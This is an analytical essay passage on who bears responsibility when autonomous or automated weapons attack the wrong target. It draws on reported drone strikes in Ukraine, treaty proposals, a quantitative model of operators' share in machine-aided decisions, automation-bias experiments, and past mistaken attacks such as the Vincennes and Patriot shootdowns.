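A commander may be able to narrow the search. If the munitions searched only a box of 2 square kilometres around the last known position of each of the five launchers, they would cover 10 square kilometres, and the chance of a wrong attack would fall from 86 to about 18 per cent. Any launcher that had left its box would escape. A long mission would also raise the risk again, to about 70 per cent after six hours if new traffic replaced the old every hour.

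### Foreseeing a death but not the victim

A wrong attack was very likely on the wide mission, so the commander can hardly call a driver's death unforeseeable. But nobody could have foreseen that this particular driver would die. Each driver's risk was one in 1,000, the same as on the narrow mission, and a wrong attack could have hit any of 2,000 vehicles instead of any of 40.

Precautions become harder as the number of vehicles grows. A commander concerned with 40 vehicles can find out that a school bus uses the only road at three o'clock, and wait until it has passed. A commander concerned with 2,000 knows little more than how many wrong attacks to expect on average. That average is also a poor basis for judging whether the harm would be excessive, because two wrong attacks could hit two empty trucks or two full buses.

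The victim's identity matters much less for blame, as in Himmelreich's example of the machine that kills one of two captives at random. A commander can likewise be responsible for the authorisation and its scope without being able to predict any individual attack. If the scope was unjustifiably wide, the commander is also to blame for the driver's death, though a criminal court may acquit for lack of intent.

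A wide authorisation can be justified if, for example, the five launchers are about to shoot down aircraft carrying hundreds of evacuees and no narrower search would find the launchers in time. A commander might then reasonably accept two expected wrong attacks and deserve no blame for them.

A commander is excused by facts they could not have known, not by the number of square kilometres the weapon covers. But a wider scope increases the harm from such facts. If careful tests supported an error rate of one in 1,000 but a hidden fault had raised it to one in 100, the fault would add 0.36 expected wrong attacks over 2 square kilometres and 18 over 100 square kilometres, and there might be nobody to blame for any of them. Commanders can know in advance that a wide mission carries this danger, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before launching one. If headquarters fixed the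 scope and left the commander no power to narrow it, headquarters bears most of the responsibility for its width.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In a 2024 Ukrainian test, drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The mission apparently had no limit on target types. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center.

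Ten quadcopters flew to a preset area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where a "Terminator mode" took over and searched for targets. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

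On this account, people chose the place, the time and the number of drones, and chose not to restrict the targets. The drones then selected what to hit within the area.

The evidence for the test is thin. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* notes that there is no public footage or independent confirmation. Kokhanovskyy claims first-hand knowledge of the project, but Aero Center did not take part in it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test either, and officially it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

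It is also uncertain whether these would be the first such killings. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) covers a UN report on the war in Libya. The report describes Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but does not make clear whether they had killed anyone.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the drones' autonomy does little to excuse the people who launched them. Someone who orders drones to kill everything they see in a field has in effect chosen to target everyone in it, much as an artillery commander does by shelling it. They could excuse a civilian's death only if they had good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers were there. Even then, by Kokhanovskyy's description, the drones would have attacked a soldier who tried to surrender.

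### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians: the 19-year-old student Tetiana Bubynets and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The *New York Times* investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings.

Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick its final target by itself, probably a propane tank, which its software was trained to recognise. Before it could pick a target, the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds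 that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel.

The investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it doesn't show that the drone could choose a target, since many cruise missiles also fly without a pilot. The drone's small, unencrypted Nvidia computer provided better evidence that it could. Ukrainian officials said the computer held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack.

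Ukraine is a party to the war, and journalists could check only part of its account. Officials showed them the wreckage of two such drones, and the journalists photographed the computer inside each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) uses the strike to show how hard it can be to assign blame, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But on the investigators' account, they also selected a petrol station in a city, which is normally a civilian object. The area was tiny, and the deaths were easy to foresee because a petrol station is full of fuel and people are likely to be there.

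The drone crashed before it could attack a tank, so its choice of target did not cause the deaths either. If an operator had picked out a particular tank, the drone could still have hit the same wall and killed the same people. If the investigators are right, whoever chose the station seems responsible for the deaths whether or not the drone was autonomous. It is unclear who that was, or whether they had any reason to think the station was serving the Ukrainian army.

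### When nobody can watch

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument about evidence is more persuasive. When a drone flies through jamming with no link to its pilot, nobody may be able to establish, even afterwards, what its sensors detected or why it attacked. Small Wars Journal makes the same point about missing video and operator logs, and warns that without them violations become easier to deny.

In Zaporizhzhia, the evidence survived because some drones failed to explode and their computers were readable. But the side under attack recovered it, and the superiors the commander answers to may have had nothing comparable.

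Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that such missions reduce human control "to an illusion", but this goes too far. A commander who sends one unobserved munition over 2 square kilometres of empty sea for ten minutes has determined almost everything that could happen. Moreover, a commander who knew at launch that nobody would be able to stop the weapon cannot later use that as a defence.

Observation can greatly reduce the number of wrong attacks on a wide mission. If someone noticed the first wrong attack over the 100 square kilometres and immediately recalled the other munitions, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 2 to about 0.9. If the true error rate were one in 100, the expected number would fall from 20 to about 1.

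The first mistaken attack normally warns the commander of a hidden defect, but if nobody sees that attack, the commander could go on launching in good faith. A commander who cannot watch the munitions in flight may still be able to inspect the area afterwards, as the Ukrainians reportedly did near Bakhmut, and would be at fault for not inspecting it when that was possible. An inspection can reveal a burnt-out farm truck, but probably not why the munition attacked it.

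### Why armed forces want a wider scope

Armed forces have serious reasons to let a weapon act over a wide area, since targets such as launchers move to avoid attack. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be 5 kilometres away after ten minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle would cover about 2,800 square kilometres, and a weapon limited to 2 square kilometres around the launcher's last known position would be almost useless.

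Jamming is another reason, because a drone that needs permission for each attack cannot attack once it loses its link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee drones of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which can recognise a target, lock on to it and follow it to impact with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Small Wars Journal sums up the military argument as speed, scale and survivability.

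According to Meduza, the two sides in the Ukraine war have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator has already chosen. However, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

Some states also make a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. Russia told other governments in September 2026 that they had big advantages that could reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A few small munitions that find the launchers by themselves might well do less damage than an artillery barrage over the same fields.

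A launcher's ability to move is a reason for a large search area, but not for a long list of target types or an unlimited number of attacks. A commander who has to search 79 square kilometres could compensate by sending only five munitions and letting them attack only vehicles that emit an air-defence radar's signals. Launcher crews could respond by switching off their radars, which would make the munitions less effective, but the radars could not guide missiles while they were off.

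The Bakhmut test adds little to the military case. PCWPlus notes that the Ukrainians did not use the method widely afterward, and suggests technical limits and legal concerns as possible reasons.

### Limits from the Red Cross and the UN expert group

A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) sets out what a binding treaty on autonomous weapons should contain. Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It also suggests using them only where there are no civilians, which would rule out the search for launchers over busy farmland, whether it covered 2 square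 kilometres or 100.

The proposed ban on targeting people lacks general agreement. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, calls for states to return to the proposal urgently.

The UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 2023 report called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, added the number of attacks to the list. Under this draft, states would have to ensure that the people using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. The weapon would have to stay within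 a defined perimeter and could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. It would also need a way for people to deactivate it in time, "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction.

Anticipating and controlling a weapon's effects is very close to having the foresight and control that responsibility requires. But the limits in the draft have no figures. The truck mission has a fixed area, duration and target type, so it might formally comply. It would be hard to argue, though, that a commander who cannot tell whether to expect 0.2 or 20 wrong attacks has adequately anticipated the effects. The argument would be much easier for an area of 2 square kilometres, where the expected number is between 0.004 and 0.4. The draft's "and/or" could also allow munitions that nobody can recall, provided they destroy themselves when their time runs out.

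The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL:Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026) and sent it to the convention's review conference in November. Parts of the December draft may not match the final report. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The final negotiations produced much the same distinction as the US Defense Department's, between a specific group of targets and a type of target. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said for the record that a system fits the group's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system if people specify only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to attack. That includes the loitering munitions and probably the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its operators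 apparently chose the station but left the drone to find a tank.

In the same debate over wording, one delegation argued that who determines the target matters more than when the attack happens, according to another United Nations transcript. This fits the idea that a commander can be responsible for a choice made hours before the attack, if the choice was specific enough.

Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that weapons may act autonomously within mission parameters a human has already authorised, and need not be under direct human control at every phase. That is reasonable if the parameters are narrow, but if they are wide, a human could meet this condition by approving a 100-square-kilometre area without knowing much about what is inside it.

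Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the report's main weakness as its inadequate treatment of the period after jamming cuts a drone's link, when only the decisions people made before launch can count. Limits on scope could partly make up for this if they became stricter as observation became harder. For example, a commander with a working video link and a recall button might search 20 square kilometres, while one who expected to lose contact might have to stay within 2 square kilometres and send no more than three munitions.

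## Does approving or supervising attacks make a person responsible?

A video link and a recall button help only if the person using them can tell a truck from a launcher in time. Suppose munitions searching 100 square kilometres would attack about seven vehicles, two of them civilian, unless an operator had to approve each attack. If the operator gets a clear picture of each vehicle and recognises nine out of ten civilian vehicles, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles falls from 2 to 0.2. If the operator sees only the word "launcher" and a button, they can't tell which two attacks to refuse.

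The log records the name and time of each approval, which is enough to make either operator accountable, but only the operator with the pictures had much control over whether a civilian died.

### A formula for the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to calculate how much a person adds to a machine's decisions. They call the result "causal responsibility". "Human share" is a clearer name here, because the result measures only contribution, and a person can contribute a great deal without deserving blame.

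Imagine recording many decisions and then trying to predict each one from the machine's part alone. If the machine's part always settles whether an attack goes ahead, the human share is 0. If it is no help at all in predicting the decision, the human share is 1. The general formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>m</sub>, Y<sub>a</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>) / H(Z)

Z is the resulting action. The Y terms are the machine's part: the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's part is known, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty about the action.

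For a weapon that classifies objects while a person makes the final decision, the formula becomes:

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here Y is the machine's classification, X is the person's decision, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together.

Suppose the machine advises an attack half the time, and the operator departs from its advice in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. The operator also attacks half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left after the machine's advice is −0.05 log<sub>2</sub> 0.05 − 0.95 log<sub>2</sub> 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is about 29 per cent. If the operator departs from the advice in 1 per cent of cases, the share is about 8 per cent. An operator who always follows the advice has a share of 0.

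Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects and classifies objects, a fifth of which are real targets. The operator and the machine observe different things, such as an object's appearance and its radio signals, and the operator combines the two kinds of evidence perfectly. The human share is below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as good. When both are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if they are skilled and 60 to 80 per cent if they are not, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

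In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the operator weighs the same evidence either way. But the model leaves out time. If an operator looks away for ten seconds, a munition that needs approval will not attack the truck, but one that attacks unless somebody objects may destroy it.

### What the score leaves out

A high score doesn't show good judgement. If two operators each overrule the machine in 5 per cent of cases, one because they recognise civilian trucks and the other because their hand slips, both score 29 per cent. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. One who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score 0 per cent, because the advice would still predict every decision.

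A low score doesn't excuse an operator either. An operator who approves everything without looking scores 0 but could have looked, and deserves blame if looking would have saved the driver. An operator who checks every target and finds the machine right each time also scores 0. The two would act differently only when the machine made a mistake. An armed force could test for this by including known mistakes in training exercises and counting how many each operator refused to approve.

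The formula is more useful for judging designs than for judging people. It can show that even a perfectly rational operator would contribute almost nothing to the outcome, in which case putting a human in the loop does little to make anyone responsible. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator's "role responsibility", the duties for which the operator is accountable, may not match the operator's actual influence on the outcome. They add that blaming an operator who had little influence could lead to unjustified legal liability and needless self-blame.

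### Calculated, measured and felt shares

Real people don't combine evidence perfectly, so in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with students' behavior. The students played factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed what an automated aid had concluded.

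In the first experiment, 60 students worked with both a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which got 87 per cent right. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong aids. One weighed errors as the students did, while the other was overcautious, catching almost every defective item but also flagging 65 per cent of the good ones.

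Douer and Meyer calculated the ideal human share, measured the actual share from the students' decisions, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Student's task | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
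| 1 | Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Hard | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Hard | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated and measured shares rose and fell together, but students with a hard task and a strong aid intervened far more than they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light. A weapon operator who behaved like this would have a larger share in the outcome and might cause more wrong attacks.

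The students judged their own contribution fairly well, although their ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on what they had done. A person can feel uninvolved and still think that someone is responsible. When the students were also asked whether a human using the aid "remains responsible" for the classification, their average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale, even with the strong aid.

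The participants were mostly engineering students sorting rectangles, with no lives at stake, and they got feedback immediately after every decision. An operator who approves an attack may never learn whether the vehicle was a launcher, and so has less chance to discover how accurate the machine is.

### Judging a single attack

An average over many decisions can't settle whether an operator was at fault for one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other scores how reasonable the choice was, given what the person knew:

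Reasonableness = e<sup>U(chosen action)</sup> / e<sup>U(best action)</sup>

U is the expected value of an action, which depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad the person considers it. The best available action always scores 1.

Their worked example can be applied to the munitions. Suppose the machine classifies an object as a launcher. The probability that it is one would be 72 per cent on the machine's evidence alone, 1 per cent on what the operator sees, and 8 per cent on both together. The operator refuses the attack, but the object turns out to be a launcher. About 79 per cent of the information came from the operator. The refusal still scores 1 because it was the right decision on the evidence.

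This is closer to how people judge blame, since it separates a bad decision from bad luck. But the calculation uses the operator's own values. If an operator did not care at all about harm to civilians, the formula would count attacking as reasonable, even though the object was 92 per cent likely to be civilian. A court or an inquiry would have to use the values that the law requires.

The scores between 0 and 1 are also somewhat arbitrary. In the example, attacking scores almost 0. Dividing all the values by ten would raise that score to 0.20 without changing which action is better. Because the measure takes the operator's information as given, an operator who never looked at the video could also score well. The measure therefore misses culpable ignorance, which is often why a careless commander is to blame.

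### Do future officers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. If operators approve whatever the machine recommends, their approval adds little control, even when they have the time and information to refuse.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

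In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and civilians 9 per cent. These figures count all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

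The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time and treats this as a sign of distrust. The figure is hard to interpret. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but chance determined whether the advice was correct, so the advisers described as well tested were no more reliable. The cadets did nothing wrong by trusting the description, but it did not protect them from mistakes. The same is true of a commander who relies on a poor review that looks careful.

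The results are encouraging about cadets, but they don't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. Someone supervising munitions that attack unless stopped is more likely to fail by doing nothing, because the machine gives no warning that anything is wrong.

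*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a simulation with higher imagined stakes. Participants classified ambiguous images as showing enemies or civilians, received an AI agent's opinion, and then decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Participants didn't know that the agent's opinions were random. Changing an answer to match the agent could therefore improve it only by luck. The task was not meant to resemble real military targeting, so it is better evidence of deference under pressure than of how often drone crews make mistakes.

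### When advice concerns whose lives to risk

Operators may also defer to a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse.

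After the cadets made their first choice, the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, almost exactly half of those with each kind of adviser. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their first choice.

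The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the person. But every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers anyway when asked again. The study was also small, and it used an imaginary dilemma involving millions of deaths, which is very different from approving an attack on one truck.

A person who changes their mind after getting advice is no less responsible for the decision. A cadet who hears a reason, thinks about it and accepts it still makes the decision, just as a commander does after listening to a lawyer. People are less responsible when they cannot assess the advice or have no real opportunity to reject it.

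The study measured choices but did not test the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) examined the related question of whether civilians feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. It used a version of the dictator game, in which people decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Participants shared the decision with either another person or a machine, and the type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. Decisions about money are a poor substitute for decisions about lives, but the result is a reason not to assume that working with a machine makes operators feel less responsible or guilty.

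### "Cooked" operators

In a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt (2022) describes "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. The chapter contrasts both with "cooked apples", who lack the awareness or agency to be responsible. Cooked apples may follow every order and procedure and still contribute to avoidable deaths.

An operator can lose awareness because the machine combines more data than anyone could check in the time available. A clear explanation doesn't necessarily help. Devitt warns that language models present simplified conclusions so fluently that operators may stop questioning them. Operators can lose agency even with a working refuse button, for instance if attacks come too quickly or if the whole system pressures them to agree.

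People react to this differently. Some may trust the machine too much and stop feeling responsible, while others may work around it to regain control. The students who overruled a strong aid show that taking back control can make the results worse, though they were not "cooked" in Devitt's sense, since they had time and could act freely.

Devitt also worries about operators who feel too responsible. Someone who watches a target closely before an attack may suffer moral injury (lasting psychological harm from believing that they acted wrongly), even if their part in the decision was small. Feeling guilty doesn't show that they deserve blame.

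To find such problems before a system enters service, Devitt proposes interviewing operators about specific decisions. The questions include when they felt free to apply their own considerations, when they felt capable of deciding, and when they stopped feeling responsible. If several operators say they stopped making real choices at the same point, designers know where to look for the problem. But these interviews measure only how much control operators think they have, and someone who has pressed "approve" two hundred times may feel in charge even if they never had the information they needed to refuse.

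Some operators have less chance than others of judging attacks properly, and having little or no chance doesn't always remove blame. For example, an operator who realises that the pictures are too blurred to judge, but keeps approving attacks without telling anyone, is still partly at fault.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

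Devitt applies the idea to the death of Elaine Herzberg. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed her in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, then switched to another classification, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the crash. The operator had been looking at a phone. The year before, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one and had made the safety system less sensitive because its frequent alerts distracted the drivers.

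Only the operator faced criminal liability. She was partly to blame because she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a long, monotonous task with nobody to help her stay alert, although researchers have known since the Second World War that attention fades during such work. British naval radar operators, for example, missed more signals the longer their watches lasted. The case supports Elish's idea because only the operator was held criminally liable, even though the company's choices had made her mistake more likely.

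Other research suggests that the public often reasons this way. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, reached a different result in three studies with 628 participants, who read about people and machines making decisions in driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a rule or standard, and blamed machines for this about as much as humans. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. So people do not always blame the nearest human. However, blaming a machine in a story has no consequences for the reader, while an army that wants someone to answer for a destroyed truck needs a person.

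The two findings may also fit together, because an organisation writes the rules that its operators can be blamed for breaking. Suppose the munitions' manual requires the operator to verify every target, but the screen shows only the word "launcher". If a munition hits a truck instead, the log will record that the operator approved the attack without verifying the target. Anyone who judges by the manual will conclude that the operator broke the rule, although nobody could have followed it. Most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rule, or approved the screen, knowing that the operator would have nothing to check.

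## Who answered for past mistaken attacks?

After a mistaken attack, an armed force can blame the operator, the captain, the people who designed the system, or nobody. US forces have done nearly all of these after four well-documented mistaken attacks: on an airliner in 1988, two allied aircraft in 2003, a family in Kabul in 2021 and an American fighter jet in 2024.

None of these attacks involved a weapon searching an area for targets by itself. The two warships had automated systems to track aircraft, but their captains decided to fire. In Kabul, people chose the target and fired from a remotely piloted drone. The Patriot missile batteries of 2003 came closest to autonomy, because their computers classified the targets and could launch without a further order.

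### A captain with the wrong information

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, correctly tracked a slow aircraft climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, these mistaken readings led Captain Will Rogers to order two missiles launched, which destroyed the airliner 9 miles away and killed all 290 people aboard.

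Rogers had about seven minutes between the plane's take-off and the launch. The plane did not answer radio warnings, and an operator had picked up a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft. But an officer also warned Rogers that the plane might be a commercial flight.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described the leaked findings of the Navy's inquiry into the downing of Iran Air Flight 655, which cleared Aegis and faulted its operators. Those findings somewhat understated the system's part, since the large screens in front of the captain, Rogers, did not show altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for passing information to Rogers without checking it properly. The inquiry file, Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances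 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, includes a memo in which the defense secretary approved the findings but wanted an officer's administrative censure withdrawn. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command.

Rogers said publicly that he would carry the burden for the rest of his life, but that he had acted to defend his ship. The United States expressed regret. In a 1996 settlement the state, rather than any member of the crew, agreed to pay the victims' families about $62 million, without accepting legal liability.

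It is hard to blame Rogers much based only on what he believed when he gave the order. But in 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had presented the inquiry's findings, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which officials had not disclosed in 1988. If Rogers could have avoided the fight with the gunboats, he may deserve some blame for putting his crew in a position where they had to identify an aircraft in minutes. Investigators can miss that earlier decision if they examine only what happened after the aircraft appeared on radar.

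### A crew with the wrong machine

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

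The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and the equipment to link it directly to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States. Its crew had trained to react quickly to generic threats, with little practice in spotting false alarms, and had followed the rules for self-defence.

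The operators had some control, since they could have held fire. They were much less able to foresee the mistake, because the machine showed a missile flying at them and their training gave them little reason to doubt it. Most of the fault seems to lie with whoever set the criteria, planned the training and sent the battery into action without its equipment.

Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. On that account, the system fits the American definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The humans could have stopped the attack but didn't realise they needed to.

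The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, which gave the Patriot batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. At that scale, even an error rate of one in a million would produce a few mistakes.

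No officer seems to have publicly accepted blame for either shootdown, and no punishment of the crews became public. If the crew that shot down the Tornado went unpunished, that may have been fair. But it is unclear whether the people who approved the criteria and the training ever had to answer for them.

### "Fully responsible" for someone else's decision

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They believed it was carrying explosives for another attack. The car belonged to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation and had been transporting water containers. A missile from a Reaper drone killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

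Analysts interpreted the drone's video and the commander of the team running the strike approved the launch, so the drone itself did not decide whom to attack. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes). A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but Said considered this easy to miss in real time.

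General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, apologised in September and said he was "fully responsible" for the strike. In this report's terms, he accepted accountability. Other people had watched the car and decided to fire, and nothing made public showed that McKenzie had personally misjudged the evidence.

Said left the question of discipline to commanders. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for recommendations from another general and from McKenzie, who had accepted responsibility. They recommended no punishment for anyone, McKenzie included, and Austin agreed. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments.

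Punishing the people involved would have been unfair if they had all made an honest and reasonable mistake. But after eight hours of surveillance, lack of time to check is a weaker excuse than it was on the Vincennes. The attackers also had some control over how they checked. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions, a precaution that might have helped.

Ramos also accepted responsibility in front of a superior, for a mistaken attack in Afghanistan in 2009, but had personally made the decision to attack. All the reports had agreed, yet Ramos does not use this as an excuse, and writes, "I still got it wrong."

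This is Ramos's own recollection seventeen years later, not the finding of an inquiry. In it, Ramos both controlled the attack and was accountable for it, though it is unclear whether Ramos deserved blame. Ramos thinks an AI system that detected contradictions in the evidence might have prevented the mistake, but opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground. Ramos could say "my decision" about firing at that location. An officer who sends out loitering munitions can say it about the launch, but not in the same way about the attack on a particular vehicle.

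### A captain who could have known

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Hours after the group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and cruise missiles at the group. The Gettysburg then fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile hit the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed just behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

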